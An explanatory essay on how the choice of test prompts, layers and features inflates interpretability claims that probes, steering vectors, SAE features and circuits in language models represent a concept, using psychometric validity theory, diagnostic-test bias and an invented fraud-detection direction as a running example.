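# How the choice of test prompts inflates claims about what features in language models represent

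## What it means to say that a feature tracks a concept

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained model between its input and its output. Many of its findings say that some part of a language model's internal state corresponds to a concept, such as sentiment, truth, refusal or the city of Paris. The evidence comes from test prompts, sometimes only a few dozen, written or chosen for the purpose, but the claim usually covers any text the model might process. Psychologists and educational testers face the same problem when they infer a general trait from a short questionnaire. They discuss it as a question of test validity, and most of their vocabulary applies to language models with little change.

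### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the running list. The running total is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, in slightly simplified form, as

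$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(x) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $h_0(x)$ is the starting list. The two terms in the sum are layer $k$'s updates from attention, which carries information from one token position to another, and from the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. The value of $h_\ell$ at one token position is an *activation*. It is a point in a space with one dimension per list entry, often several thousand.

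A *direction* is a vector in that space. Multiplying it by an activation entry by entry and adding up the products gives a single number, the projection, which serves as the score. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues describe this as the claim that a concept has a direction $\phi$ such that $\phi^\top h(x)$ roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding $\phi$ to the activation shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. They find support for a weak version, in which this holds for some concepts, and substantial evidence against the claim that it holds for all of them.

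An invented case, the *fraud direction*, shows how a team would build one. The team wants to know from the activations whether a user is asking for help with fraud. It writes 200 pairs of short sentences. One sentence of each pair states the intent openly ("Help me fake an invoice so I can cheat a client"), and its partner keeps the wording close but drops the intent ("Help me write an invoice so I can bill a client"). The team runs all 400 sentences through the model and records the activation at one layer, at the last token. Then it averages the 200 fraud activations, averages the 200 honest ones, and subtracts:

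$$d = \mu_+ - \mu_- = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{i=1}^{200}\left(h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\right)$$

The two expressions agree because, for matched pairs, the difference between the averages equals the average of the differences (*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, 2026). A new prompt's score is its projection onto $d$, usually after rescaling $d$ to length one.

This *difference of means* is a common method. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) applies it to about 50 pairs per behaviour, and warns that people also use the name loosely for related methods, such as taking the main axis along which the paired differences vary. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes an early method that used the difference between a single pair of prompts, and a later one that averages over many pairs.

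What ends up in $d$ depends on the pairs. Suppose each activation is a sum of concept directions, $h(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j(x)\,\phi_j$, where $\alpha_j(x)$ is the strength of concept $j$ in prompt $x$. Then

$$d = \sum_j \left(\bar\alpha_j^{+} - \bar\alpha_j^{-}\right)\phi_j$$

with bars for averages over each group. Any property whose average strength differs between the two groups leaves its share in $d$. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) states the matching condition: the subtraction approximately isolates the target when everything else has similar averages on both sides. If the team's fraud sentences are also blunter than their partners, $d$ points partly towards fraud and partly towards bluntness, and nothing in the arithmetic reveals the proportions.

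### Probes, dictionary features, steering vectors and circuits

Training a *probe* gives a similar result. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) defines probing as fitting a small predictor, often a linear one, that decodes a labelled property from an internal vector while the language model stays frozen. In the fraud example, the team could fit a logistic regression to its 400 activations. The regression's weights also form a direction, one that minimises classification errors.

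A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train, without labels, to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is an SAE feature. A person or another model names the feature after inspecting the texts on which it is active, so the feature is found before it is matched to a concept. According to *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), such a feature can be called interpretable only if it responds reliably to the concept in the input and changing it changes the same concept in the output.

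A *steering vector* is a direction $d$ that researchers add to the activations $h$ while the model runs, giving $h' = h + \beta d$, where $\beta$ sets the strength. They may also ablate a direction, which means subtracting its contribution, and watch what the model stops doing.

A *circuit* is larger than a feature. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the model's computation, where the nodes are components or features and the edges are the flow of information between them. One line of circuit research looks for the smallest set of components sufficient for a capability, and it defines the capability as a dataset of queries that exercise it. The circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset, so what the finding means depends partly on the choice of queries.

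Each of these objects is a number or a mechanism that someone has labeled with the name of a concept. Validity theory examines whether that label is justified.

### What psychologists mean by validity

Some tests can be checked against a clear standard. An employer who gives applicants a block-stacking test can compare the scores with later job performance, and a spelling test can sample the words pupils were supposed to learn. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) addressed tests of qualities that no outside criterion or agreed body of content fully defines. They called such a quality a *construct*, an attribute, such as anxiety or hostility, that psychologists postulate and assume is reflected in test performance.

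Cronbach and Meehl's example is a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That coefficient is enough to describe how well X predicts sweating. It isn't enough to show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might equally measure academic ambition. To decide between the two, the investigator has to work out what else should be true under each reading. For example, X should correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness if it measures anxiety, and with vocational aims if it measures ambition. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of such expected relations a *nomological network*, and held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network. The criterion first used to check a measure can even stop being the standard. People first judged temperature by touch and came to trust thermometers because the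 readings roughly agreed with touch, but nobody today would correct a thermometer by touch.

"A request for help with fraud" is a construct in this sense. Human raters will disagree about many real requests, a court's verdict comes too late and depends on other things, and the text alone often doesn't show what the person intends. The 400 labels in the team's set are beyond dispute only because the team wrote the sentences to have clear labels.

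In the analogy with psychological testing, the fraud direction, read at the team's chosen layer and token position, corresponds to the questionnaire, and the prompts correspond to the people who take it. Testing the direction only on blatant fraud and plainly honest business is therefore like testing an anxiety questionnaire only on patients in acute panic and unusually calm volunteers.

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) names two major threats to construct validity. The first is *construct underrepresentation*, in which the assessment leaves out important parts of the construct. The fraud pairs, for example, contain no euphemisms, no long conversations in which the purpose emerges at the fifth message, and no user who describes a swindle as a marketing plan. The second is *construct-irrelevant variance*, in which scores vary with something other than the construct, such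 as the bluntness of the fraud sentences. The paper also describes *construct-irrelevant easiness*, in which clues in the format of an item let some test takers answer correctly for the wrong reason. If "fake" or "cheat" occurs in every fraud sentence and in none of the honest ones, a detector for those words would pass the team's test.

Messick thought both threats operate in every assessment. In the fraud example, both also inflate the result. Short, explicit sentences leave out the hard cases and supply clues that make the remaining cases even easier.

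He applied the word *valid* to the meaning people give to scores and to what they do because of that meaning, and he was equally firm that "Validity is not a property of the test or assessment as such." This has become the official view in the field. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review for psychologists who study language models, traces it to the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), which the American Educational Research Association publishes jointly with two other professional bodies. On this view, we can't say whether the fraud direction is valid until we specify what it is supposed to measure and for which use. Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, asks for this to be specified as an explicit chain of inferences from score to conclusion.

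The psychologist Denny Borsboom disagrees. He holds that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, which makes validity a property of the test itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) treats the two positions as complementary, with the causal one describing what must be true for a test to be valid and the other describing how to argue that it is. This seems right for concept directions. Researchers can get causal evidence by editing a prompt and checking whether the score changes, but they still have to say which prompts they expect the effect to hold for.

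### Reliability and held-out accuracy

Reliability, the consistency of scores, is easy to mistake for validity. Lin distinguishes internal consistency (several indicators of one construct agree with each other), test-retest reliability (the same instrument gives the same result on another occasion) and parallel-forms reliability (equivalent versions of the prompt give the same result). A direction can do very well on the first two. The fraud score barely changes when the same prompt is run again on the same software. If the team rebuilds the direction from a different half of its pairs, it may get almost the same vector, perhaps with a cosine similarity of 0.97 (an invented number). Both checks would give the same results if the direction measured bluntness rather than fraud.

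Cronbach and Meehl observed that high internal consistency may lower validity. Items written to the same pattern agree because they share that pattern. A more varied set of fraud requests would give a less consistent direction, but it might track fraud better.

Accuracy on held-out items is the usual evidence in machine learning. The team builds its direction from 160 pairs and tests it on the other 40. A common measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for generalising from such a figure: the test items are independent of the model under test, they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. The test result then estimates how well the method would do on further draws from the same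 distribution. For the fraud direction, that distribution is the set of sentences this team would write following its own instructions. No split of the 200 pairs can show whether those sentences resemble what users type.

Held-out accuracy also doesn't show what determines a probe's scores. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows that two probes can predict a concept equally well even though their scores mix it with a correlated attribute in different proportions. For this reason, psychologists ask for discriminant evidence, meaning evidence that the score stays the same when only the other attribute changes.

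### Four claims of rising strength

The statement "this direction represents fraud" can mean any of the following:

1. The direction separates these prompts.
2. It separates prompts of this kind.
3. It tracks the concept across real usage.
4. The model uses it to produce behaviour.

Suppose a linear probe is trained to detect fraud from 400 activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Unless the points happen to lie in some special arrangement, the probe can separate them perfectly under any assignment of labels, including one made by tossing a coin. Perfect separation of the training prompts is therefore no evidence that the probe found anything about fraud. Testing whether it did requires new prompts.

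Say the team gets an AUROC of 0.99 on its 40 held-out pairs (this and the other numbers in this paragraph are invented). The second claim is then in good shape. Now suppose that in real usage one fraud request in ten states its purpose openly, and that the direction ranks the other nine no better than chance. AUROC is an average over positive items, so even if honest requests score just as they did in the test, the figure for real usage is

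$$0.1 \times 0.99 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.549$$

which is barely above guessing. Both figures would be correct. They describe different populations of prompts, and only the second bears on the third claim.

Real honest requests may also score higher than the team's clear-cut examples did, as when a novelist wants a convincing swindler or a bank employee asks for sample scam letters to train colleagues. Cronbach and Meehl made a related point that if two groups should overlap on a trait, a test that separates them almost perfectly is to some degree invalid. Requests for help with fraud shade into requests for help with sharp practice and ordinary exaggeration, so an AUROC of 0.99 suggests that the team's items left out the borderline cases.

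A probe meant to detect a concept may partly track something else. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) cites studies in which probes for ethical frameworks partly tracked surface patterns in benchmark templates and generalized only partly to new phrasings. For sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) grades the evidence behind a label. The weakest evidence is a set of selected examples that activate the feature. Stronger evidence is that the label predicts the feature's activity on unseen positive and negative texts, and the strongest is that the label still holds up when tested on hard negatives, which resemble the concept but are not examples of it.

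The fourth claim is that the model uses the feature. A feature's score can closely track fraud in every kind of real conversation even if no later layer uses that component. Researchers test for use by intervening on the component, for example by removing it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports removing directions for capitulation, the tendency of a model to flip its answer, in three models. The first direction had a probe score of 0.632, which was statistically significant against a carefully built null, and the second scored 0.710. Removing either had no effect on behaviour. Removing the third, which scored 0.778, reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, but in the first case the information was present and, as far as the intervention shows, unused.

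*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different approach, examining the SAE features best aligned with a probe that distinguishes true from false statements. These differed from the features that mattered most to the model's output, and features tied only to the probe mainly changed the probe's reading. Selecting features by how active they were, as well as by their alignment with the probe, was better at finding the ones that drive behaviour. The causal analysis relies mostly on this one probe, so it is uncertain how common the mismatch is.

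Establishing the fourth claim does not establish the third, either. Suppose that adding the fraud direction makes the model refuse harmless requests. Bluntness or the word "fake" might be causing the refusals, and *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* makes the general point that a causal effect does not by itself identify the concept responsible for it. Researchers have also found a direction that steers the model towards or away from refusing, but Barez and colleagues caution that its existence does not make it the only representation of refusal or a complete one. Likewise, an intervention on the team's own 200 pairs would show that the model uses the direction on those pairs, but whether it does so on other prompts would still need testing.

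Which claim matters depends on the purpose. A company that wants an alarm for fraudulent requests needs the third claim to hold but not the fourth. A researcher who wants to explain why the model refuses needs the fourth, at least for the prompts under study. The word *feature* tends to blur this distinction. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it, so accuracy alone can't justify calling the fraud direction a feature.

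### Validity theory in AI evaluation

Since 2025 several authors have applied this theory to AI, mostly to benchmarks, which test a model's behaviour and not its internals. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity. Items came only from readily available datasets in 12.3% of the benchmarks, and only from random sampling of a defined space of tasks in 7.0%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) examines whether scores on benchmarks for the same ability converge and whether they differ from scores for other abilities. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should lay out the network around a capability such as reasoning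 before they write any test items. He remarks in passing that interpretability has so far mainly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition or the recall of particular places.

Klein's study is one of the few to apply the same theory to concept probes. It tests linear readouts in two models, of seven and nine billion parameters, but not nonlinear probes or SAE features.

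## Choosing test items the method can handle

The fraud team fixed the wording of its 400 sentences before computing any scores. Its *domain of use*, all the inputs its claim covers at their real-world frequencies, is everything users type to the model. Its *selection rule*, whatever decides which of those inputs enter the test, was roughly "short sentences that state the intent openly". The team did not pick this rule to improve its scores, and choosing items after seeing results is a different problem. But a rule adopted in advance can also inflate a result if it mainly admits inputs on which the method succeeds. In interpretability, such rules mostly keep to a format the method needs, keep the prompts the model answers correctly, or keep clear examples and drop borderline ones.

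### Formats the method needs

Many circuit experiments rely on *patching*, in which researchers run the model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the same token position in the other, and see how the output changes. The two prompts therefore have to line up token by token. If a name is one token in one prompt and two in the other, every later word shifts by one position, and activations after the name are copied to the wrong word.

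Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built their test sentences around this kind of constraint. They studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called *indirect object identification*. They generated sentences from 15 templates, using a list of 100 English first names and a list of 20 common words for places and objects. Every word on the lists was one token long. To knock out a component, they replaced its activation with an average over sentences from the same template. This average makes sense only if the token at each position plays the same grammatical role in all of those sentences.

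The answer is also a single token, which makes scoring simple. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) had the same model generate text freely and checked the first word. It was correct on 79.7% of their 300 sentences. The two studies used different templates and word lists, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the scoring method.

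These restrictions are still common. Barez and colleagues note that most current circuit-discovery methods explain how a model produces one specific token, and that behaviour spread over many tokens remains hard to analyse. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) could run their subtraction test on only one of three models, Llama 3.1, because Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 split numbers into digits instead of giving the answer as one token.

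The fraud team's example is a matched pair of eleven-word sentences that differ in two words. A swindle that emerges over five messages can't be made honest by replacing two words, so a team that insists on matched pairs will never test on such a swindle.

How much such a gap matters depends on the claim. Radiologists face a similar problem when a scan is unreadable. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a meta-analysis of coronary CT scans that compared ways of handling unreadable scans. Counting them as errors gave an area under the curve (AUROC) of 0.93, while other approaches, including leaving them out, gave 0.96 to 0.99. Counting unreadable inputs as errors would make sense when evaluating a fraud alarm, since an alarm that gives no reading on a conversation misses any fraud in it. It wouldn't make sense when testing whether the model represents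 fraud, because a missing measurement isn't evidence against a representation.

### Prompts the model answers correctly

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, *causal tracing*, runs the model three times. In the first run, the model completes the prompt normally. In the second, the researchers add noise to the subject's name, which lowers the probability of the right answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal state from the first run, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

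Causal tracing tests which internal states restore a model's correct answer, so it needs prompts the model can already answer correctly. Meng and colleagues therefore had GPT-2 XL complete fact prompts, kept the cases where it produced the correct object before any other capitalised word, and sampled 1,000 of them. For larger models, they reused these prompts but dropped those the larger models would have answered differently. The traces pointed to the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name, and they proposed that these layers recall facts.

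Their filter ensures the answer is right, but a model can be right without recalling anything. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, inspected the 1,209 known facts behind this result. They judged that the model's answers for 510 of them probably relied on heuristics, such as assuming that a person with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden. They also marked 365 as unlikely to be memorised, because few people looked up the subjects on Wikipedia.

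The researchers then built separate sets of prompts for exact recall, heuristics and guesswork, and repeated the tracing on each. In GPT-2 XL, only the exact recall set showed a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. A mixture of all three sets broadly reproduced the published result, even though two thirds of its prompts came from the heuristics and guesswork sets.

This supports the original account for facts that the model does recall. It also means that a minority of "known facts" can determine the pattern in the average over all of them. Saynova and colleagues don't treat their mixture as proof that the earlier sample was mixed. Their filters detect only that a heuristic was available, not whether the model used it.

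### Why selection inflates an estimate

The argument that a selection rule has inflated a result runs as follows:

1. The claim concerns a whole domain, such as everything users type.
2. The evidence comes from the part of the domain that a selection rule lets in.
3. The method succeeds more often on the inputs that the rule lets in than on the others.
4. Nothing in the analysis corrects for this, for example by testing a sample of the excluded inputs.
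5. The measured success rate is therefore higher than the rate in the domain.

The argument doesn't apply to a researcher who claims nothing beyond the tested format, because the first premise is then false. A careful reader can usually check the second and fourth premises against the published method. The third is harder to check because it concerns inputs for which there are normally no results.

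There is an exact expression for the size of the error. Let $Y$ be 1 if the method succeeds on an input and 0 if it fails. Let $S$ be 1 if the rule keeps the input and 0 if not, and let $p$ be the share of the domain that the rule keeps. Then

$$E[Y \mid S=1] - E[Y] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,S)}{p}$$

This follows because the mean success over the kept inputs is $E[YS]/p$. Subtracting $E[Y]$ gives $(E[YS] - p\,E[Y])/p$, and the numerator is the covariance of success and selection.

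Suppose the fraud direction is right on 90% of the inputs that the rule keeps, which make up 40% of the domain, and on 20% of the rest (invented numbers). Its success rate over the whole domain is

$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.48$$

The covariance is $0.36 - 0.4 \times 0.48 = 0.168$. Dividing by 0.4 gives 0.42, which is the difference between 90% and 48%.

The error also equals the share of inputs left out times the difference in success rate between the kept and excluded inputs, here $0.6 \times 0.7$. If the team had kept 40% of the inputs at random, the expected difference would be zero, and so would the expected error. If nobody has tested the excluded 60%, the success rate there could be anything from 0 to 100%, so a 90% success rate on the kept inputs is compatible with a rate anywhere between 36% and 96% for the whole domain.

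Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested GPT-2 small on 300 sentences that used eight different objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which someone hands over "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. When they repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%. They advise anyone building a new set to exclude such ambiguous objects or to report results for each object separately. Excluding "the keys" from their own set would raise accuracy from 79.7% to 92.5% without any change in the model, whereas reporting by object would still show the failure.

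Zhang and colleagues tested published and automatically discovered circuits on the prompts that a correct-answers rule excludes. They replaced the rest of the model's activity with averages or other stand-ins and checked how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. The circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand matched the full model's answer on 99.5% of the sentences the model gets right and 15.2% of those it gets wrong.

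The model gave the wrong name in only 884 of 100,000 test sentences, so leaving those out would raise average agreement by just 0.7 percentage points, from 98.8% to 99.5%. That is harmless when estimating the average, but it is a serious omission when explaining why the model chooses the names it does, because the circuit mostly gives the right name where the model gives the wrong one.

When a model makes many errors, a circuit's average match with the model's answers also drops. On a set of difficult science questions, a circuit in Gemma 2 matched 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. The model had failed on 38.4% of the questions used to find the circuit. If it fails equally often on the test questions, counting only right answers would overstate the circuit's overall match by about ten points.

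Circuits don't always match a model's right answers more often than its errors. On a Python documentation task, one circuit matched 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the right answers. Where the gap does appear, some of it may come from close calls, where two answers get nearly equal scores and a small disturbance changes which one ranks first. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with right answers that were equally close. For one circuit in Llama 3.1, agreement on right answers then fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% on errors. On the indirect-object task, the gap remained. Keeping only right answers can thus remove many close calls along with the errors.

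### Leaving out the middle

Researchers also deliberately remove borderline cases. Saynova and colleagues set strict thresholds because they wanted clean examples of each kind of prediction and did not need to classify every prompt. Their heuristics set uses invented people, and their exact-recall set excludes any fact that their filters link to a surface cue such as the name. Astrid Lindgren, a famous author with a Swedish-sounding name, belongs in neither set if the name filter flags her.

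They then trained a small network to use the causal traces to classify prompts as ordinary text or one of the three kinds of fact completion. Its accuracy was 72% to 78%, depending on the model, compared with 25% for guessing among the four categories. The clean kinds of prompt evidently produce different traces, but there is no reason to expect the same accuracy on ordinary prompts.

In the fraud example, leaving out the middle affects AUROC directly, because AUROC is an average over pairs of one fraud request and one honest request. Suppose half the requests on each side are borderline (all numbers in this paragraph are invented). The direction ranks a clear fraud above a clearly honest request 99% of the time. It succeeds 85% of the time when one of the two is borderline, and 60% when both are. Each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the pairs, so the figure for the domain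 is

$$\frac{0.99 + 0.85 + 0.85 + 0.60}{4} \approx 0.82$$

A test with only clear examples would report 0.99.

Correlations rise in the same way. Psychologists use the term *extreme-groups design* for a study that compares only people at the two ends of a scale. Suppose raters grade how fraudulent each request is, and the direction's score equals a constant $b$ times the grade plus noise that is equally large at every grade. If the grades have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the correlation $r$ between grade and score satisfies

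$$r^2 = \frac{b^2\sigma^2}{b^2\sigma^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Now let the team choose items whose grades are $u$ times as spread out. Only $\sigma$ changes, to $u\sigma$, and the new correlation is

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With $r = 0.4$ and $u = 2$, this gives 0.66. The direction itself is the same as before.

If the grades follow a bell curve, the team would have to keep only about the top 6% and the bottom 6% to double the spread. Keeping the top and bottom quarters raises the spread by 36% and the correlation to 0.51. But a team that writes its own items can make them as extreme as it likes. The slope $b$ stays the same, so extreme groups are an efficient way to find out whether a relation exists, but they give a poor estimate of how strongly score and grade correlate in the domain.

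Medical researchers call a version of this problem *spectrum bias*. In a case-control study of a diagnostic test, they recruit patients with the disease separately from people without it. Pavlou and colleagues explain that the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which inflates sensitivity, the share of ill people the test detects. The controls tend to be "the healthiest of the healthy", which inflates specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test clears.

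A review of 184 studies measured this effect with the *diagnostic odds ratio*, which is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. The ratio was about three times as high in case-control studies as in studies that recruited everyone from one population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a ratio of 16, and tripling that to 48 is like raising both figures to about 87%. A second review estimated the factor at 4.9, but its confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so its result is also compatible with no inflation.

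Easy controls don't always inflate a result. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) pooled studies of a genetic test, then removed four that had recruited controls who weren't suspected of having the disease. Accuracy barely changed. In the remaining five studies, sensitivity was 0.80 and specificity was 0.99, though these estimates are imprecise. This may be because the test detects DNA from the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, which should be absent both in healthy people and in people with other spinal diseases.

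*Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* (2026) found the reverse of the expected pattern. AI systems that look for dying bone in the hip had a diagnostic odds ratio of 423 in four studies with diseased controls and 111 in eight studies with healthy ones. The comparison is between different studies, so the type of control may not be the cause. Still, the third premise of the argument needs evidence in each case, whether the test is of a fraud direction or a hip scan.

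### When selection lowers a score

The formula for extreme groups also works for values of $u$ below 1. If the chosen items are half as spread out as the domain, a correlation of 0.40 falls to 0.21. Psychologists call this *restriction of range*. For example, a university that admits only applicants with high entrance scores may find that those scores hardly predict grades, because the admitted students' scores differ so little.

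A filter for known facts could remove many of the prompts on which the model is unsure. The model's confidence would then vary less among the remaining prompts, so a probe that reads confidence would have less variation to track.

Difficult test sets can have a similar effect. Pavlou and colleagues note that leaving out clear-cut cases lowers both sensitivity and specificity. If the fraud team tested only requests its raters had disagreed on, and most ordinary requests are easy to judge, the AUROC would understate how well the direction sorts ordinary traffic. But the difficult set would be the right one if the company planned to use the direction only on messages that human reviewers had found hard to classify.

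### The defence from idealisation

One objection is that scientists routinely isolate clean cases. Wang and colleagues chose the indirect-object task because it is linguistically meaningful and "admits an interpretable algorithm". They compare such narrow, detailed studies to work on model organisms in biology, which often produces findings that hold well beyond one species. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on what a science of AI would require, that every theory must choose what to explain and what to treat as a confounder. On this view, using only one-token names is an ordinary simplification, like ignoring friction in a physics lesson.

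The defence holds fully for the claim that a direction separates the tested prompts, or prompts of that kind. It also holds for the claim that the model uses a component on those prompts, and for claims that something exists. Wang and colleagues disabled the attention heads that usually copy names and found that other heads took over. A single clean task is enough to show that such backups exist.

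Testing only items the method can handle doesn't support the claim that a direction tracks a concept across real usage, because that claim is partly about how common the messy cases are and what happens in them. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes research that describes an individual case from research that seeks general laws. Mapping one model's components can be enough for the first, but the second needs a sample that represents the population. Trott thinks interpretability research mostly has the second aim. His main concern is whether findings carry over from one model to another, but he also mentions generalizing across prompts. *Case Study*, an online audit of the indirect-object circuit, notes a generalization of this kind. The evidence comes from template sentences, but the conclusion concerns "the IOI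 task", and it is unclear whether the circuit handles natural sentences.

A frictionless slope is useful in physics because the theory also includes a way to add friction back. Interpretability researchers could do the equivalent by stating which properties of the input they count as a nuisance and then varying them. Biderman and colleagues observe that AI researchers often make such choices without saying so.

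Wang and colleagues describe the indirect-object circuit as an algorithm that finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other. The object that changes hands plays no part. Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of attention head and token position that the circuit had left out. On new test sentences, the circuit's agreement with the model's errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with the model's right answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. The larger circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. When the researchers gave the added heads the information they would have read if the object had been a snack, and left the rest of the sentence unchanged, the circuit switched to the right name in 107 of those 137 cases. The object, which the idealised task treats as filler, therefore helps decide which name the model picks.

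## Choosing test items, layers or features after seeing the results

Suppose the fraud team computes its direction at each of the model's 32 layers, scores the 40 held-out pairs at every layer, and publishes the score for the best one. The team wrote the prompts before computing anything, but it used the scores to choose which result to publish, a practice called *selection on the outcome*. Researchers also do this when they show only the prompts on which an explanation looked clean, the feature that best matched a concept, or the steering strength that changed the model's behavior most. *Voodoo and circularity errors* (Vul and Pashler, 2012) discusses the problem in brain imaging, where it is called circularity or non-independence.

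Write the observed score of candidate $i$ as $X_i = \tau_i + \varepsilon_i$. Here $\tau_i$ is the score it would get on an unlimited supply of items of the same kind, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the luck of this sample, which averages zero for each candidate. If $i^*$ is the candidate with the highest observed score, then

$$E[X_{i^*}] = E\left[\max_i X_i\right] \ge \max_i \tau_i \ge E[\tau_{i^*}]$$

On average, the winner's published score is therefore at least as high as its true score, and it is higher whenever luck can change which candidate wins.

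New items of the same kind expose this error, because the winner's luck averages zero on them. If a rule fixed in advance also introduced an error, the new items won't expose or correct it, because the same rule chose them.

### Cureton's chance items

In a classic 1950 article, *Validity, Reliability, and Baloney*, the psychologist Edward Cureton made up test items whose answers came from pure chance, so the items carried no information about the students. He then kept the items whose answers happened to agree with the students' grades and used them to score the same students. These scores correlated strongly with the grades, which gave the test a high validity coefficient.

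To see how this can happen, suppose 30 students each answer 80 items, and a separate coin toss decides each answer.

1. A single item's correlation with the grades averages zero, but in a class of 30 it typically strays by about $1/\sqrt{29} \approx 0.19$ in either direction.
2. The tester keeps the 20 items with the highest correlations. The top quarter of a bell curve averages 1.27 standard deviations above the middle, so the kept items have an average correlation $\bar r$ of about 0.24.
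3. The tester adds up the $k = 20$ kept items. Their small agreements with the grades accumulate, while the rest of their variation partly cancels out. If the items have nothing in common except their agreement with the grades, the total score's correlation with the grades is about

$$\frac{k\bar r}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\bar r^2}} = \frac{20 \times 0.24}{\sqrt{20 + 380 \times 0.056}} \approx 0.74$$

Item 7 was kept because, in the original class, its coin happened to land heads mostly for students with good grades. If a new class takes the same 20 items, the coins are tossed again, and nothing links the new tosses to the new students' grades. The expected correlation is therefore zero, and a result of 0.74 would be about four standard deviations away.

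Choosing items by their observed relation to a criterion is still a legitimate way to build a test, and it can find useful items that nobody would have thought of. Test developers expect the first coefficient to shrink, so they report the one from a new sample.

The fraud direction is built this way too, since the team computes its 4,096 weights from the observed differences between the fraudulent and honest sentences. Scoring the direction on the 40 held-out pairs guards against weights that fit those sentences by chance. But when the team also uses the 40 pairs to choose the layer, the best score on them is no longer an independent test, because the pairs helped select the direction being tested.

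### Deleting items until the rest agree

Test developers can also select items by how well they fit a measurement model. The Rasch model, for example, gives the probability that person $p$ answers item $i$ correctly as

$$P_{pi} = \frac{e^{\theta_p - b_i}}{1 + e^{\theta_p - b_i}}$$

where $\theta_p$ is the person's ability and $b_i$ the item's difficulty. A given advantage in ability raises the log-odds of success by the same amount on every item. Developers look for items whose answers depart from this pattern, delete the worst, fit the model again, and sometimes repeat this until the remaining items fit.

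Some of the improvement is luck. If 100 items all fit the model and each check wrongly flags an item 5% of the time, about five will appear to misfit. Deleting them makes the fit look better than it will be for new test takers.

Deleting test pairs after seeing the results can narrow what the test covers. Suppose the fraud team had included 40 pairs with euphemistic requests. It might find that the activation differences for these pairs line up poorly with the average difference, and discard them as noise. The remaining differences would be more consistent and the direction more stable, but the team would have lost its only examples of disguised fraud. Testing on new pairs filtered the same way would not reveal the loss. Deleting a pair is easier to defend when the reason lies in the pair itself, such as a misprint or a label that raters reject without seeing the pair's score.

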